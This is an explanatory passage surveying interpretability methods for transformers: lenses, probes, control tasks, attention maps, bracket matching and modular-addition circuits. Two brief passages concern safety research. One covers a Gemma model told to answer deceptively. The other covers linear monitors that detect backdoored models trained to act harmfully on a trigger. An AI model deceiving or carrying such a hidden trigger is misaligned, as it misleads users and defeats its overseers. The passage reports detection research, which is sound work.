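Mismatched formats are a practical problem in language models too. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) applied the unembedding readout to a sample text in GPT-Neo-2.7B and got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. The readout was also biased towards certain tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits. By the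 same measure, the final predictions of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by only 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues identify two causes. The readout leaves out the updates of all later layers, and if those updates are not zero on average, the final matrix receives a vector unlike any it met in training. The model's format also drifts gradually with depth. Their remedy, the tuned lens, fits a matrix $B_\ell$ and a constant vector $c_\ell$ for each layer and applies them before the usual readout:

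$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(B_\ell x_\ell + c_\ell)$$

The model's weights stay fixed while the lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, not the correct answer. Extracting information that the model fails to express in that prediction therefore doesn't reduce the lens's training loss. If the model gives a wrong answer, the lens learns to predict that wrong answer.

In the example with the finished answer, $B_\ell$ could undo the change of format by turning the first dimension into the second, so the lens would score 100 per cent before the feedforward layer. For identity and swap with fixed attention weights, $B_\ell$ could not do the lookup, so the lens could score at most 75 per cent, like other linear readouts, again ignoring layer normalisation.

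Belrose and colleagues also tested the lens by finding the directions whose removal most changed its output, then removing the same directions from the model's own vectors at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. The effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and they found no direction that was important to the lens's output but not to the model's. In a related test on Pythia 160M, the lens and the model responded less similarly to interventions at early layers, so a tuned lens is less reliable there.

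Because the lens learns to predict the end of the computation, it can also hide the steps in between. Barez and colleagues report evidence that it skips intermediate steps more than the plain unembedding readout does. They describe a newer alternative, the Jacobian lens, which measures how small changes in an intermediate vector affect the final vectors and averages this over many prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final}}}{\partial x_\ell}\right], \qquad \text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell x_\ell)$$

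In the two-dimensional example, this derivative includes the later copying step. Multiplying $(y,0)$ by it gives $(y,y)$, so the lens shows the answer before that step, even though it wasn't trained to predict it. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method worked best between about 38 and 92 per cent of the model's depth.

### A probe and an output that disagree

In the examples so far, the model eventually gives the answer that the probe found. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, studied questions for which it often does not. They used 80 yes-or-no questions whose prompts contradict common knowledge, for instance by describing a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The correct answer follows the prompt. They fitted a linear probe to the vector at the last token of the prompt, using only questions in which the evidence agreed with common sense, and then applied it unchanged to the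 80 others. They compared it with the model's own output from the same run, in eight instruction-tuned models:

| Readout | Accuracy across models |
|---|---|
| Trained probe at its best layer | at least 97% |
| Unembedding readout at an intermediate layer | 50–58% |
| The model's actual answer | 35–53% |

A probe can therefore be almost perfect even when an unembedding readout is near chance. But here the later layers do not reliably turn the information the probe detected into the model's answer. Changing the form of the question raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.26 on the ordinary yes-or-no question to 0.99 when the model chose between two lettered options for the direction of cause and effect.

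The probe's score needs some caution because, as Ding and Zhang acknowledge, their labels partly coincided with the format of the question. A probe fitted on one question template averaged about 67 per cent accuracy on others. Their interventions had mixed results. Shifting the vector along a single direction derived from the commonsense questions changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Replacing the whole vector at layer 27 with one from a matched commonsense question corrected 57 per cent of 42 wrong answers, but that layer is very near the end of the model, so the replacement may simply have carried over the matched question's answer.

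### Probes that learn the task themselves

Training a probe avoids the format problem but creates another, because some of the accuracy may come from what the probe has memorised. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this in ELMo, an older language model built from LSTMs. Their probes had to assign one of 45 parts of speech to each word. In the control task, every distinct word received a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it occurred. The model could not have learned these labels, so a probe could predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its label. The difference between real and control accuracy is the probe's selectivity:

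| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score equally well on the real labels, but the large nonlinear one can memorise almost any assignment of labels to words. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not consistently help.

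A trained probe's accuracy can change between layers because the inputs have become easier or harder to recognise, even if the model has made no progress towards the answer. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

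Control tasks require many distinct inputs. With identity and swap, there are only four prompts and 16 ways to assign them two labels. A linear probe on the sum of the task and data vectors can fit 14 of these labelings perfectly and get three of the four prompts right in the other two. Its average accuracy on random labels is therefore about 97 per cent, above the 75 per cent ceiling for the real answers. Selectivity would be negative, even though the probe's failure on the real labels is the informative result.

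*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a more general objection. It questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe, since a random label is still a function of the word, and the model's vectors contain the word's identity. The paper's own probing method scored 74.5 per cent on random part-of-speech labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the worst method in the comparison by selectivity, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite.

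### Information that the model does not use

Even a highly selective probe may detect information that the model does not use to produce its answer. In the network for identity and swap, task identity can stay in the residual stream after the feedforward layer has looked up the answer. A probe for the task would still score 100 per cent there, although no later step uses the information.

Erasing task identity shows whether a layer comes before or after the lookup. Before the lookup, erasure makes `I a` and `S a` look the same, so the network can get only half of the answers right. Erasure has no effect after the lookup. Repeating the test at each layer shows how far into the network the answers depend on task identity.

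Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which they used to remove properties such as part of speech from the vectors of the language model BERT and measure the effect on its word predictions. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) reports that high probe accuracy does not mean that the model uses the property for its main task. It also cites earlier work by Ravichander and colleagues in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require.

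Removing one direction is often not enough, because a probe may find the same property in other directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore fitted a probe, removed its direction, and repeated both steps on what remained. Even then, a null result is ambiguous because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may have a redundant copy or another route to the same behaviour. A large effect can also mislead if the erasure damaged unrelated information.

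Circuit probing starts from the model's weights instead of its activations. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, use it to test whether a particular attention or feedforward block produces a hypothesised variable. Without changing any weights, they learn which of the block's neurons to keep, looking for a small set whose outputs form a separate cluster for each value of the variable. If they find such a set, they test whether the model needs the variable by removing the set and seeing what the model can no longer do.

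One circuit-probing experiment resembles the task-token setting. The input contained a task token, three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a separator at which the model gave its answer. The first task required $a \bmod 29$ and $b \bmod 31$, and the second required $a \bmod 29$ and $c \bmod 23$. After the attention block, linear probes and circuit probing both found the two remainders that the current task needed but not the third. Nonlinear probes decoded the third as well, so a reader relying on them might have concluded that the model computed all three remainders on every prompt.

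When Lepori and colleagues removed the neurons for the variable that both tasks shared, performance collapsed on both. Removing the neurons for a variable that only one task needed destroyed performance on that task but left some on the other. Amnesic probing did not reveal this difference.

The linear result fits the half of the routing claim that concerns attention, since the information that reaches the answer position in usable form depends on the task. It gives less support to the other half, because the remainders were already available after attention. This is possible because each remainder depends on a single input token, so computing it doesn't require combining inputs.

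### Which part of a probe's direction matters

The direction a probe finds can affect behaviour even when many of the features most closely aligned with it do not. *Decodability is Not Causality* examines such a case in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was told to answer deceptively when judging factual statements true or false. At layer 20, a linear probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

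The researchers divided the probe's direction into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, here one of 16,384. They ranked the features in two ways. One ranking measured how closely each feature pointed along the probe's direction. The other measured how much a small change in the feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features of the two rankings had only 12 in common. The researchers then removed groups of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped:

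| What they removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Features high in both rankings | 13% with 16 features, 27% with 54 |
| Features high only in the probe's ranking | 6% |
| Random features | 1% |
| The whole direction of the probe | 18% |

The model answered "True" or "False" in every case, so the flipped answers do not reflect a general breakdown. Removing probe-only features shifted the probe's score almost five times as much as removing shared features, but changed far fewer answers.

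The title suggests a stronger conclusion than these numbers support. The probe's direction does influence the model, since removing it flips 18 per cent of answers, but the probe's weights don't show which features carry that influence. Features selected partly by how strongly they were active flipped 17.6 per cent of answers, nearly three times as many as the 16 features best aligned with the probe. The features ranked highest by sensitivity alone flipped only about 5 per cent, so sensitivity by itself was no better a guide than alignment with the probe.

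The contrast between the groups also shrinks in a stricter test. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and measured flips on the other half, shared features flipped 12 per cent of answers and probe-only features 8.5 per cent. They regard the direction of the flips as further evidence of a causal role, because 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way. However, the model had answered "True" to 710 of those 800 statements, so 12 per cent of the "True" answers changed and 4 per cent of the others, a much smaller imbalance. These results all come from a single model, mostly at one layer.

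During training, a property can also remain as easy to decode while the loss becomes relatively less sensitive to small changes in it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 linguistic properties through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. They compared a probe's selectivity with the share of the training loss's gradient that fell in the probe's directions, corrected for chance and for a control task. For part of speech, the gradient measure peaked early and then declined, while selectivity rose to a plateau. Gradients describe only the effects of small changes, so this result is weaker evidence about whether the model uses the property than an ablation would be.

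### What probes are good for

Probes take little compute. Researchers can run a model once on each prompt, store the vectors from every layer and fit all the probes afterwards, whereas patching needs a new run for every component and position they test. Even the tuned lens, which needs more training than an ordinary probe, took Belrose and colleagues less than an hour per model on one machine with eight GPUs. They describe their search for causally important directions as computationally intensive by comparison.

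A failed linear probe can also be informative if it had enough training data and the conclusion is limited to what a linear map can detect. If a well-trained probe for task identity performs at chance at some position, a later component cannot recover the task from that vector by a linear step alone. If a probe for the answer stays at the 75 per cent ceiling before a feedforward layer and reaches 100 per cent after it, the answer was not already in linearly readable form after attention. Neither result rules out information in nonlinear form, such as Saurez and colleagues found in their division model.

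For some purposes, such as monitoring, it does not matter whether the model uses what the probe finds, because a monitor needs only a reliable signal. Barez and colleagues describe models that researchers had trained to behave harmfully when a trigger appeared. A linear detector on the models' internal vectors identified the triggered cases with a score above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

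When the accuracy of the unembedding readout jumps after a feedforward layer, trained probes can also help narrow down where to intervene. If the answer can already be decoded with a trained probe before that layer, the next components to patch are the attention heads and earlier layers. If only the task and the symbol can be decoded there, the feedforward layer is the better candidate.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests such guidance directly. The researchers patched internal vectors from a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, and fitted probes to predict which vectors would recover the correct answer. Vectors from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could have done fairly well just by recognising a vector's position. As a control, they fitted new probes after shuffling the success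 labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 original probes at the layers in the main analysis outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

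## What a high attention weight shows: the case of bracket matching

Attention maps are the other half of the usual evidence for the routing claim. Researchers often take a large weight on the task token as a sign that the network gets the task from that token. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, examined this kind of inference on bracket matching, which has a well-understood algorithm with an obvious corresponding attention pattern. Most of their trained networks solved the task with other patterns.

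### The pattern one would expect

A Dyck language consists of sequences in which all brackets match and nest correctly. With round and square brackets, `[()]` is valid and `([)]` is not. The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open. In their main experiments, Wen and colleagues used two types of bracket, a maximum depth of four and training sequences of fewer than 28 tokens.

The network predicts the next token. Several opening brackets may be possible, but a closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, so at most one is possible. After `( [ ]`, for example, the only legal closing bracket is `)`.

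A conventional parser matches brackets with a stack. It puts each opening bracket on top of the stack and removes it when the matching closing bracket arrives, so the top bracket always determines which closing bracket is legal. The corresponding attention pattern puts the weight on the last unmatched opening bracket. Ebrahimi and colleagues reported such stack-like patterns in trained networks in 2020, and Yao and colleagues supported the idea with a mathematical analysis a year later.

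### Why uniform attention also works

Suppose the first layer has already worked out the type and depth of every bracket. In the second layer, let an opening round bracket that raises the depth to 1 have the value vector $r_1$, and an opening square bracket that raises it to 2 the vector $s_2$. Each closing bracket has the negative of its partner's vector, and a marker at the start of the sequence has a value of zero. Two very different heads then produce the following sums for `( [ ]`:

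| Token | Value vector | Stack-like weight | Uniform weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | $0$ | 0 | 0.25 |
| `(` | $r_1$ | 1 | 0.25 |
| `[` | $s_2$ | 0 | 0.25 |
| `]` | $-s_2$ | 0 | 0.25 |
| Weighted sum | | $r_1$ | $0.25\,r_1$ |

In the architecture that Wen and colleagues analyse, layer normalisation rescales the attention output to length one before it is added to the residual stream. Both heads therefore pass on the same vector, so no later computation can depend on which head produced it.

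When more brackets are open, the uniform head leaves the feedforward part to select among them. For `( [ ( )`, the head produces a multiple of $r_1 + s_2$, which contains both brackets that are still open. The residual stream also contains the current depth, 2, so the feedforward part can look up which type of bracket is open at that depth. A stack-like head would make this selection itself.

The first layer can also use uniform attention. It averages +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one, and averages the start marker in a separate dimension. With the marker, `( [ ]` has four tokens, so the bracket average and the marker average are both 1/4, and their ratio is the depth, 1. Without the marker, a prefix and the same prefix written twice would have identical averages, even when their depths differ. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with uniform attention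 in both layers can generate such sequences at any length. Diffuse attention can also carry task identity when a network has to infer the task from a whole sequence of states.

### The balance condition

The cancellation in this example is a general requirement. Let $u_j = e^{q \cdot k_j} v_j$ be what token $j$ contributes to the last position before the softmax divides by the total, leaving out the part that layer normalisation subtracts. For every matching pair, Wen and colleagues' first theorem requires

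$$u_{\text{open}} + u_{\text{close}} = 0$$

For example, suppose the pair `[ ]` left a remainder of (0, 0.1), while an unmatched `(` contributed (1, 0) and an unmatched `[` contributed (−1, 0). If 1,000 such pairs followed each unmatched bracket, the sums would be (1, 100) and (−1, 100), which layer normalisation would turn into roughly (0.01, 1) and (−0.01, 1). The first sequence must be closed with `)` and the second with `]`, but each added pair makes the two vectors harder to tell apart. A network that is optimal at every length therefore cannot leave a remainder.

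This constrains only the ratio between the weight on an opening bracket and the weight on its partner, which must stay the same whichever closing bracket comes last, so that the two fixed value vectors always cancel. If the closing bracket's vector is twice as long as the opening bracket's, the closing bracket must always receive half as much weight. The condition does not fix how the weight divides between different pairs, so many maps besides the uniform one satisfy it. A second theorem covers networks that are only nearly optimal on sequences of length $N$. In these networks the pairs need not cancel exactly, but the remainders must shrink in proportion to $1/N$ relative to the rest of the attention output.

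### What training produced

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one head per layer. All reached at least 97 per cent accuracy at predicting closing brackets on sequences like those in training. Most of the second-layer attention maps were not stack-like, and they differed between random initialisations of the same network. Networks with attention fixed at uniform weights scored above 99 per cent.

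To measure the variety, the researchers summed the squared differences between the entries of two maps. On one sequence of 16 brackets, the maps of networks from 40 initialisations differed by 2.20 on average with position information and by 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random maps. Learned maps can differ by more than random ones, because the rows of random maps tend to be diffuse, while a single pair of rows that put all their weight on different positions adds 2 to the sum. In three-layer networks, the third-layer maps differed by about 24 to 26 on other sequences, against a random baseline of 3.33, so different networks must have learned sharp but conflicting patterns.

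Both theorems assume a minimal first layer, whose output depends only on a bracket's type and depth. When Wen and colleagues imposed such a layer, the attention maps varied much less, and the average difference between them fell to 0.24. Changing the learning rate or how the layer encoded type and depth still altered the maps.

The trained networks also had not learned the exact algorithm. Their accuracy was far from perfect on sequences of 400 to 500 tokens. It improved when the researchers added a training objective that penalised the networks for changing their predictions after a balanced block was placed before the sequence. The uniform construction is exact at any length, so a more accurate network would not necessarily be more stack-like.

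The first theorem's balance condition is sufficient only with the unusual placement of layer normalisation described above. In a standard GPT block, the attention output joins the residual stream before normalisation. After `(` and 1,000 pairs of `[ ]`, uniform attention gives the open bracket a weight of 1/2,002, so its signal is tiny compared with what is already in the stream. Wen and colleagues expect a similar condition to remain necessary in a standard block. They also stress that their results concern inspecting single components and do not rule out understanding how a particular network works as a whole.

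An attention map with a clear pattern can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer network to copy its input, and its attention head appeared to attend only to closing brackets. This pattern is unrelated to copying, which the network can do without attention because each token is already in the residual stream at its own position.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Doubts about attention maps began with an older type of text classifier, which combined an LSTM with a single attention layer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against the common practice of presenting the attention weights as the reason for a prediction. In one example, a network classified a film review as negative with much of its attention on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights, which emphasized words such as "was", that gave practically the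 same output. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

They also compared the weights with the output's sensitivity to each word. The rank correlation averaged between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. In simpler networks that processed each word separately before the attention layer, it averaged between 0.48 and 0.84. This is likely because an LSTM's vector at "waste" also contains information about the surrounding words, so a weight on that position applies to them too. The same is true of a transformer after its first attention layer.

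Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen those weights separately for each text and inserted them into a network that had learned to use others. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought a fair alternative would be a whole trained network that produces different weights. They also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

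As a first control, they fixed the weights at uniform. On one news dataset, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, barely changed (0.964 to 0.960), so they considered the dataset useless for settling the question. On medical records of diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then supplied various weights to a simple network that processed each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, it scored 0.404 with uniform weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the LSTM's weights. It scored only 0.503 with adversarial weights, which came from a network they had trained to attend differently. The adversarial weights also did badly on two sentiment datasets, but on records of anaemia they worked as well as the LSTM's.

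The Dyck experiments meet the requirement to use whole trained networks, since each network learned its own attention map. But bracket matching fails Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test, because a network can solve it with uniform attention weights. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence about tasks where uniform weights would ruin performance.

### Short value vectors

Even in a task that needs learned weights, an attention weight does not measure influence. As in the earlier example with `F` and `m`, a large weight on a short vector may add less to the residual stream than a small weight on a long one. Value-weighted attention corrects for this by replacing each weight with the length of the contribution, $\lVert A_{ij} W_O v_j \rVert$.

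The length of a contribution is still an imperfect measure of its influence. If `F` contributes (0.09, 0) and `m` contributes (0, 0.3), value-weighted attention ranks `m` higher. But if the next layer uses only the first dimension, only `F`'s contribution affects that layer.

### Attention sinks

Many heads in language models put most of their attention weight on the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink. The softmax forces the weights to add up to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant to it. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) classified heads by their most pronounced attention pattern. In Pythia 410M and the three larger models tested, at least 70 per cent of heads fell into the first-token class.

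Suppose a head puts 0.95 of its attention weight on a start marker with the value vector (2, 0), and 0.05 on the task token, whose value vector is (0, 4) for `F` and (0, −4) for `G`. The marker adds (1.9, 0) to the head's output in every prompt, because the first position cannot attend to later tokens. The task token adds (0, 0.2) for `F` and (0, −0.2) for `G`, so it alone distinguishes the two tasks. Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its value vector still ranks the marker higher, at 1.9 compared with 0.2.

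Removing the first column from the map and rescaling the rest would give the task token a weight of 1 whether its original weight was 0.05 or 0.9, so the map would no longer show how active the head was.

### Later layers that cancel or transform

A later layer can also change what a head has contributed. Suppose attention adds (3, 0) from `F` and (0, 1) from `m`. A feedforward layer then adds $-0.9\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ to the first dimension and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ to the second. This leaves 0.3 from `F` and 2 from `m`, so the contribution from `F` falls from three times that of `m` to less than a sixth of it.

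Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, extended value-weighted attention to include the effects of feed-forward blocks. These blocks are nonlinear, so the output for a sum of inputs is generally not the sum of the outputs for each input. To divide the output into one share per input, they used integrated gradients, a method that scales all the inputs up from zero together and adds up how strongly the output responds to each one along the way. The shares add up to the actual output, and the length of each share becomes an entry in the new map.

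They ranked token pairs before and after each component and measured the change as one minus the rank correlation. Feedforward layers changed the map by an average of 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, and by more in particular layers. Layer normalisation changed it by 0.27 in BERT-base and 0.38 in GPT-2. The feedforward layers tended to strengthen links between words that form a unit, such as "soap" and "opera", but the surrounding residual connections and normalisation partly cancelled these effects.

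The new map still divides credit between tokens and cannot show which function the layer computes. If a neuron is active only when `F` and `m` occur together, as in a lookup table, neither token produces the output alone, so each token's share of the credit depends on the method's rule for dividing it.

### Changing the weights, removing the heads

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested the importance of attention weights by changing them. They studied function tokens, meaning articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which might help a model retain context. In every head and layer, they added a constant to the match scores of these tokens before the softmax:

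$$A'_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k} + \delta_j\big)$$

Setting $\delta_j = 2$ for function tokens and 0 for all others raised the average attention weight on function tokens five positions back by 16 to 24 per cent. Performance did not measurably improve in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. In OPT-1.3B, gains at some distances roughly cancelled losses at others, and two runs on LLaMA-3.2-3B showed signs of harm. Inserting commas at clause boundaries did improve predictions over spans of 40 to 80 tokens. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens matter because of what their internal vectors contain rather than how much attention they receive.

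The intervention changed attention less than the size of the constant suggests. Adding 2 to a token's attention score multiplies its weight before normalisation by about 7.4, but the final weight on function tokens rose by only 16 to 24 per cent. In a head with otherwise unchanged inputs, a rise that small would require function tokens to already hold roughly 80 per cent of the attention. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the shift only at a distance of five tokens, while the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. Because they changed every head in the same way, the experiment is stronger evidence against using average attention to measure importance than against using the attention map of a particular head.

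Xu's recipe tests particular heads. It screens them by selectivity, the weight on a chosen target divided by the share that uniform attention would give it:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{weight on the target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ the number of target positions. In a sequence of 256 tokens with one target, a weight of 0.2 gives a selectivity of 51, just above Xu's usual threshold of 50. If the same head puts 0.7 on the first token, its selectivity for that token is about 179, and sorting heads by their strongest pattern would label it a sink. Xu therefore checks every head for the pattern of interest.

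The next step is to remove the selected heads and, separately as a control, an equal number of other heads from the same layers. One test used a 51-million-parameter model that had to recall a code word from earlier in the text. Four heads in the first layer had been selected based on how varied their outputs were, and their attention maps showed them attending to the code word. Removing them reduced accuracy from about 0.96 to 0.20, whereas removing four other heads from that layer had no effect.

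Xu screened three larger models for induction heads. When a sequence contains `A B` and later `A` again, such a head attends to the token after the first `A`, which lets the model predict `B`. Heads above the threshold accounted for 94 to 100 per cent of the ablation effect. But the models' baseline scores on the artificial test were only 1 to 4.8 per cent.

Ablating a head removes everything it copies, from the target and from elsewhere. This can confirm that a head with a suggestive attention map matters, but not that it matters because of its attention weight on the target. Testing that would require changing only the head's attention weights.

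### Where maps help, and what averages hide

Attention maps have been most useful for finding candidate heads when researchers knew in advance which position should matter, as in Xu's experiments. They are also easier to interpret in early layers, where a position's vector still mostly represents its own token.

Whether the heads with readable maps are the important ones depends on how importance is tested. Wen and colleagues compare two earlier studies. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads one at a time and found that the most important head in a layer was usually not interpretable. Voita and colleagues removed heads gradually while the rest of the network adapted, and most of the remaining heads had a recognisable function. Wen and colleagues suggest that the second procedure better reflects how heads work together, but the remaining heads may have changed their roles during the removal.

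Averaging attention maps over inputs can hide a perfectly regular pattern. For example, a head might always put all its weight on the last unmatched opening bracket. In `( [ ] [ ]` that bracket is at position 1, and in `[ ] ( ( )` it is at position 3. Averaged over the two inputs, the last row of the map shows 0.5 at positions 1 and 3, the same as for a head that splits its weight equally between them on every input. The averaged one-layer map from the task-token experiment could also hide attention that moves between positions from one input to the next.

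Averaging over heads loses information in a similar way. If one of 12 heads puts 0.9 on the task token and the others put 0.01, the mean is about 0.08, as it would be if all 12 put 0.08 there. A sink can also dominate an average. When Dangal and Shakya plotted mean attention against distance, the value for LLaMA-3.2-1B at exactly 100 tokens was more than three times the value at five tokens, because that distance happened to reach the start of the text. They excluded that point from their analysis.

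Averaging the same head across separately trained networks is no more reliable. Xu trained the 51-million-parameter model six times from different random seeds, and all six learned to recall the code word, but each used a different set of heads.

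## Modular addition in small transformers

Probes and attention maps are more convincing when researchers also run the suspected computation apart from the rest of the network. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) does this for a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 59, meaning it outputs the remainder when the sum is divided by 59.

### Adding numbers and variables

Each prompt assigns numbers to some variables and ends with a sum. In `c 5 f 17 + f 50 =`, `f` stands for 17, and 17 + 50 = 67, which is 8 modulo 59, so the correct next token is `8`. Either operand can be a number or one of twelve variables. The transformer has two attention layers with one head each, and one feedforward layer after the second attention layer. Exoo and colleagues left out the usual first feedforward layer because the task did not require it. They also left out biases and layer normalisation.

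Training excluded about 30 per cent of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers, whether the prompt gave the numbers directly or through variables. It also excluded prompts with certain variables on one side of the sum. The trained model scored 99.4 per cent on the withheld pairs and 99.6 per cent on prompts that put those variables on that side, so it had not simply memorised its training prompts.

The attention weights suggest how the model finds the operands. In the first layer, the equals sign attends to the two operands just before it, and each assigned number attends to the variable in front of it. In the example, the equals sign and the position of 17 then both contain a copy of the name `f`. These copies match in the second layer, so the equals sign attends to 17. It also attends to 50 directly. Attention therefore seems to retrieve the two numbers, with the addition happening in a later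 step.

Next, the researchers trained linear probes on the vector at the equals sign. The probes could predict the model's output after the feedforward layer but not before it. The failure before the layer cannot come from a mismatch with the format of the unembedding, because the probes were trained. Such a mismatch could have explained the jump that Ramesh and colleagues measured. The failure does not rule out that the answer is already present before the layer in nonlinear form.

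The third piece of evidence is the vector that enters the feedforward layer. Let $OV(a)$ be the vector that the second head copies from the number $a$ when its attention weight is 1. Exoo and colleagues compared the layer's actual input with $OV(a) + OV(b)$ and found a cosine similarity close to 1, far higher than when they shuffled the operands. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths.) The input was also nearly the same whether a sum was written with two variables or with numbers. The input is therefore little more than the sum of the two copied vectors.

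Finally, they removed everything else and computed

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{MLP}\big(OV(a) + OV(b)\big)$$

for every pair of numbers. The highest score fell on the correct answer in 99.94 per cent of cases, which is all but two of the 3,481 pairs.

This last step confirms the suggestion. The formula contains no attention weights, and its only nonlinear operation is the feedforward layer. As with the identity and the swap, no linear readout of two added terms can get every answer right, so the feedforward layer must combine the numbers. The cosine test is still necessary to show that the full model gives the layer this input, because the isolated circuit alone shows only what the layer can do.

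Fetching and adding also developed at different times in training. The isolated circuit became accurate within the first 5,000 steps, when the model could add plain numbers but not yet variables. Accuracy on variables rose sharply between steps 5,300 and 5,400, as the equals sign began to attend to them. Until about step 14,500, the model still failed whenever the variable `b` was the right-hand operand, a position where `b` never appeared in training. The equals sign attended less to `b` than to other variables, and accuracy recovered as attention to `b` grew.

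### Fourier features

The feedforward layer can add because its neurons respond to numbers as waves. Before the nonlinearity, the neuron that Exoo and colleagues display has an input close to

$$h(n,m) = \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k n}{59} + \alpha\Big) + \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k m}{59} + \beta\Big)$$

for operands $n$ and $m$, with the frequency $k = 11$. Researchers call such periodic responses Fourier features. They suit modular addition because a wave of this kind returns to its starting value after 59 steps, as the numbers do.

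A construction by Andrey Gromov, which Exoo and colleagues use in their theoretical analysis, shows how a layer can compute $n+m$ from separate waves for $n$ and $m$. Each neuron squares its input, and since $(x+y)^2 = x^2 + 2xy + y^2$, the square of the sum of two waves includes their product. In complex notation, the product of the waves for $n$ and $m$ is the wave for $n+m$. Adding up the neurons for all frequencies, with suitable output weights, gives a score of 2 to $n+m$, 1 each to $2n$ and $2m$, and 0 to everything else. For 3 + 4, the answer 7 scores 2, while 6 and 8 score 1. Exoo and colleagues show the match with Gromov's waves for one of the trained layer's 512 neurons, so the match is evidence about the form of the input but does not fully explain the later steps.

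The detailed analysis covers one training run, though Exoo and colleagues expect it to hold for others. A second run showed similar jumps in accuracy at different times. A more important limit for the routing claim is that every prompt is an addition problem, so attention selects the operands but has no task identity to route. A model trained on both `+` and `-` would also have to retrieve the operation.

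### The Clock and the Pizza

In this model, attention copies and the feedforward layer multiplies. Attention can also do the multiplying. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two kinds of one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and in the other they fixed all the attention weights at the same constant. Both usually placed the numbers on circles:

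$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

where $p$ is the modulus and $k$ a whole number that differs from one circle to another.

For the network with ordinary attention, they adopted an account that Neel Nanda and colleagues had given of a similar model, and named it the Clock. The network adds the two angles by means of the identities

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
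$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

and gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the sum.

On an ordinary clock face, with $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 11 and 3, the network starts with the points (0.87, −0.5) and (0, 1). The identities give (0.5, 0.87), which lies at 60 degrees, so the answer is 2.

The identities require multiplying a number computed from $a$ by a number computed from $b$. Attention can do this because a head multiplies its values by weights that also depend on the tokens. If the weight on the first token is $0.5 + 0.1\cos wb$ and the head copies $\cos wa$ from that token, the output contains the term $0.1\cos wa\cos wb$.

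With constant weights, attention can only average the two points:

$$\tfrac12(E_a + E_b) = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

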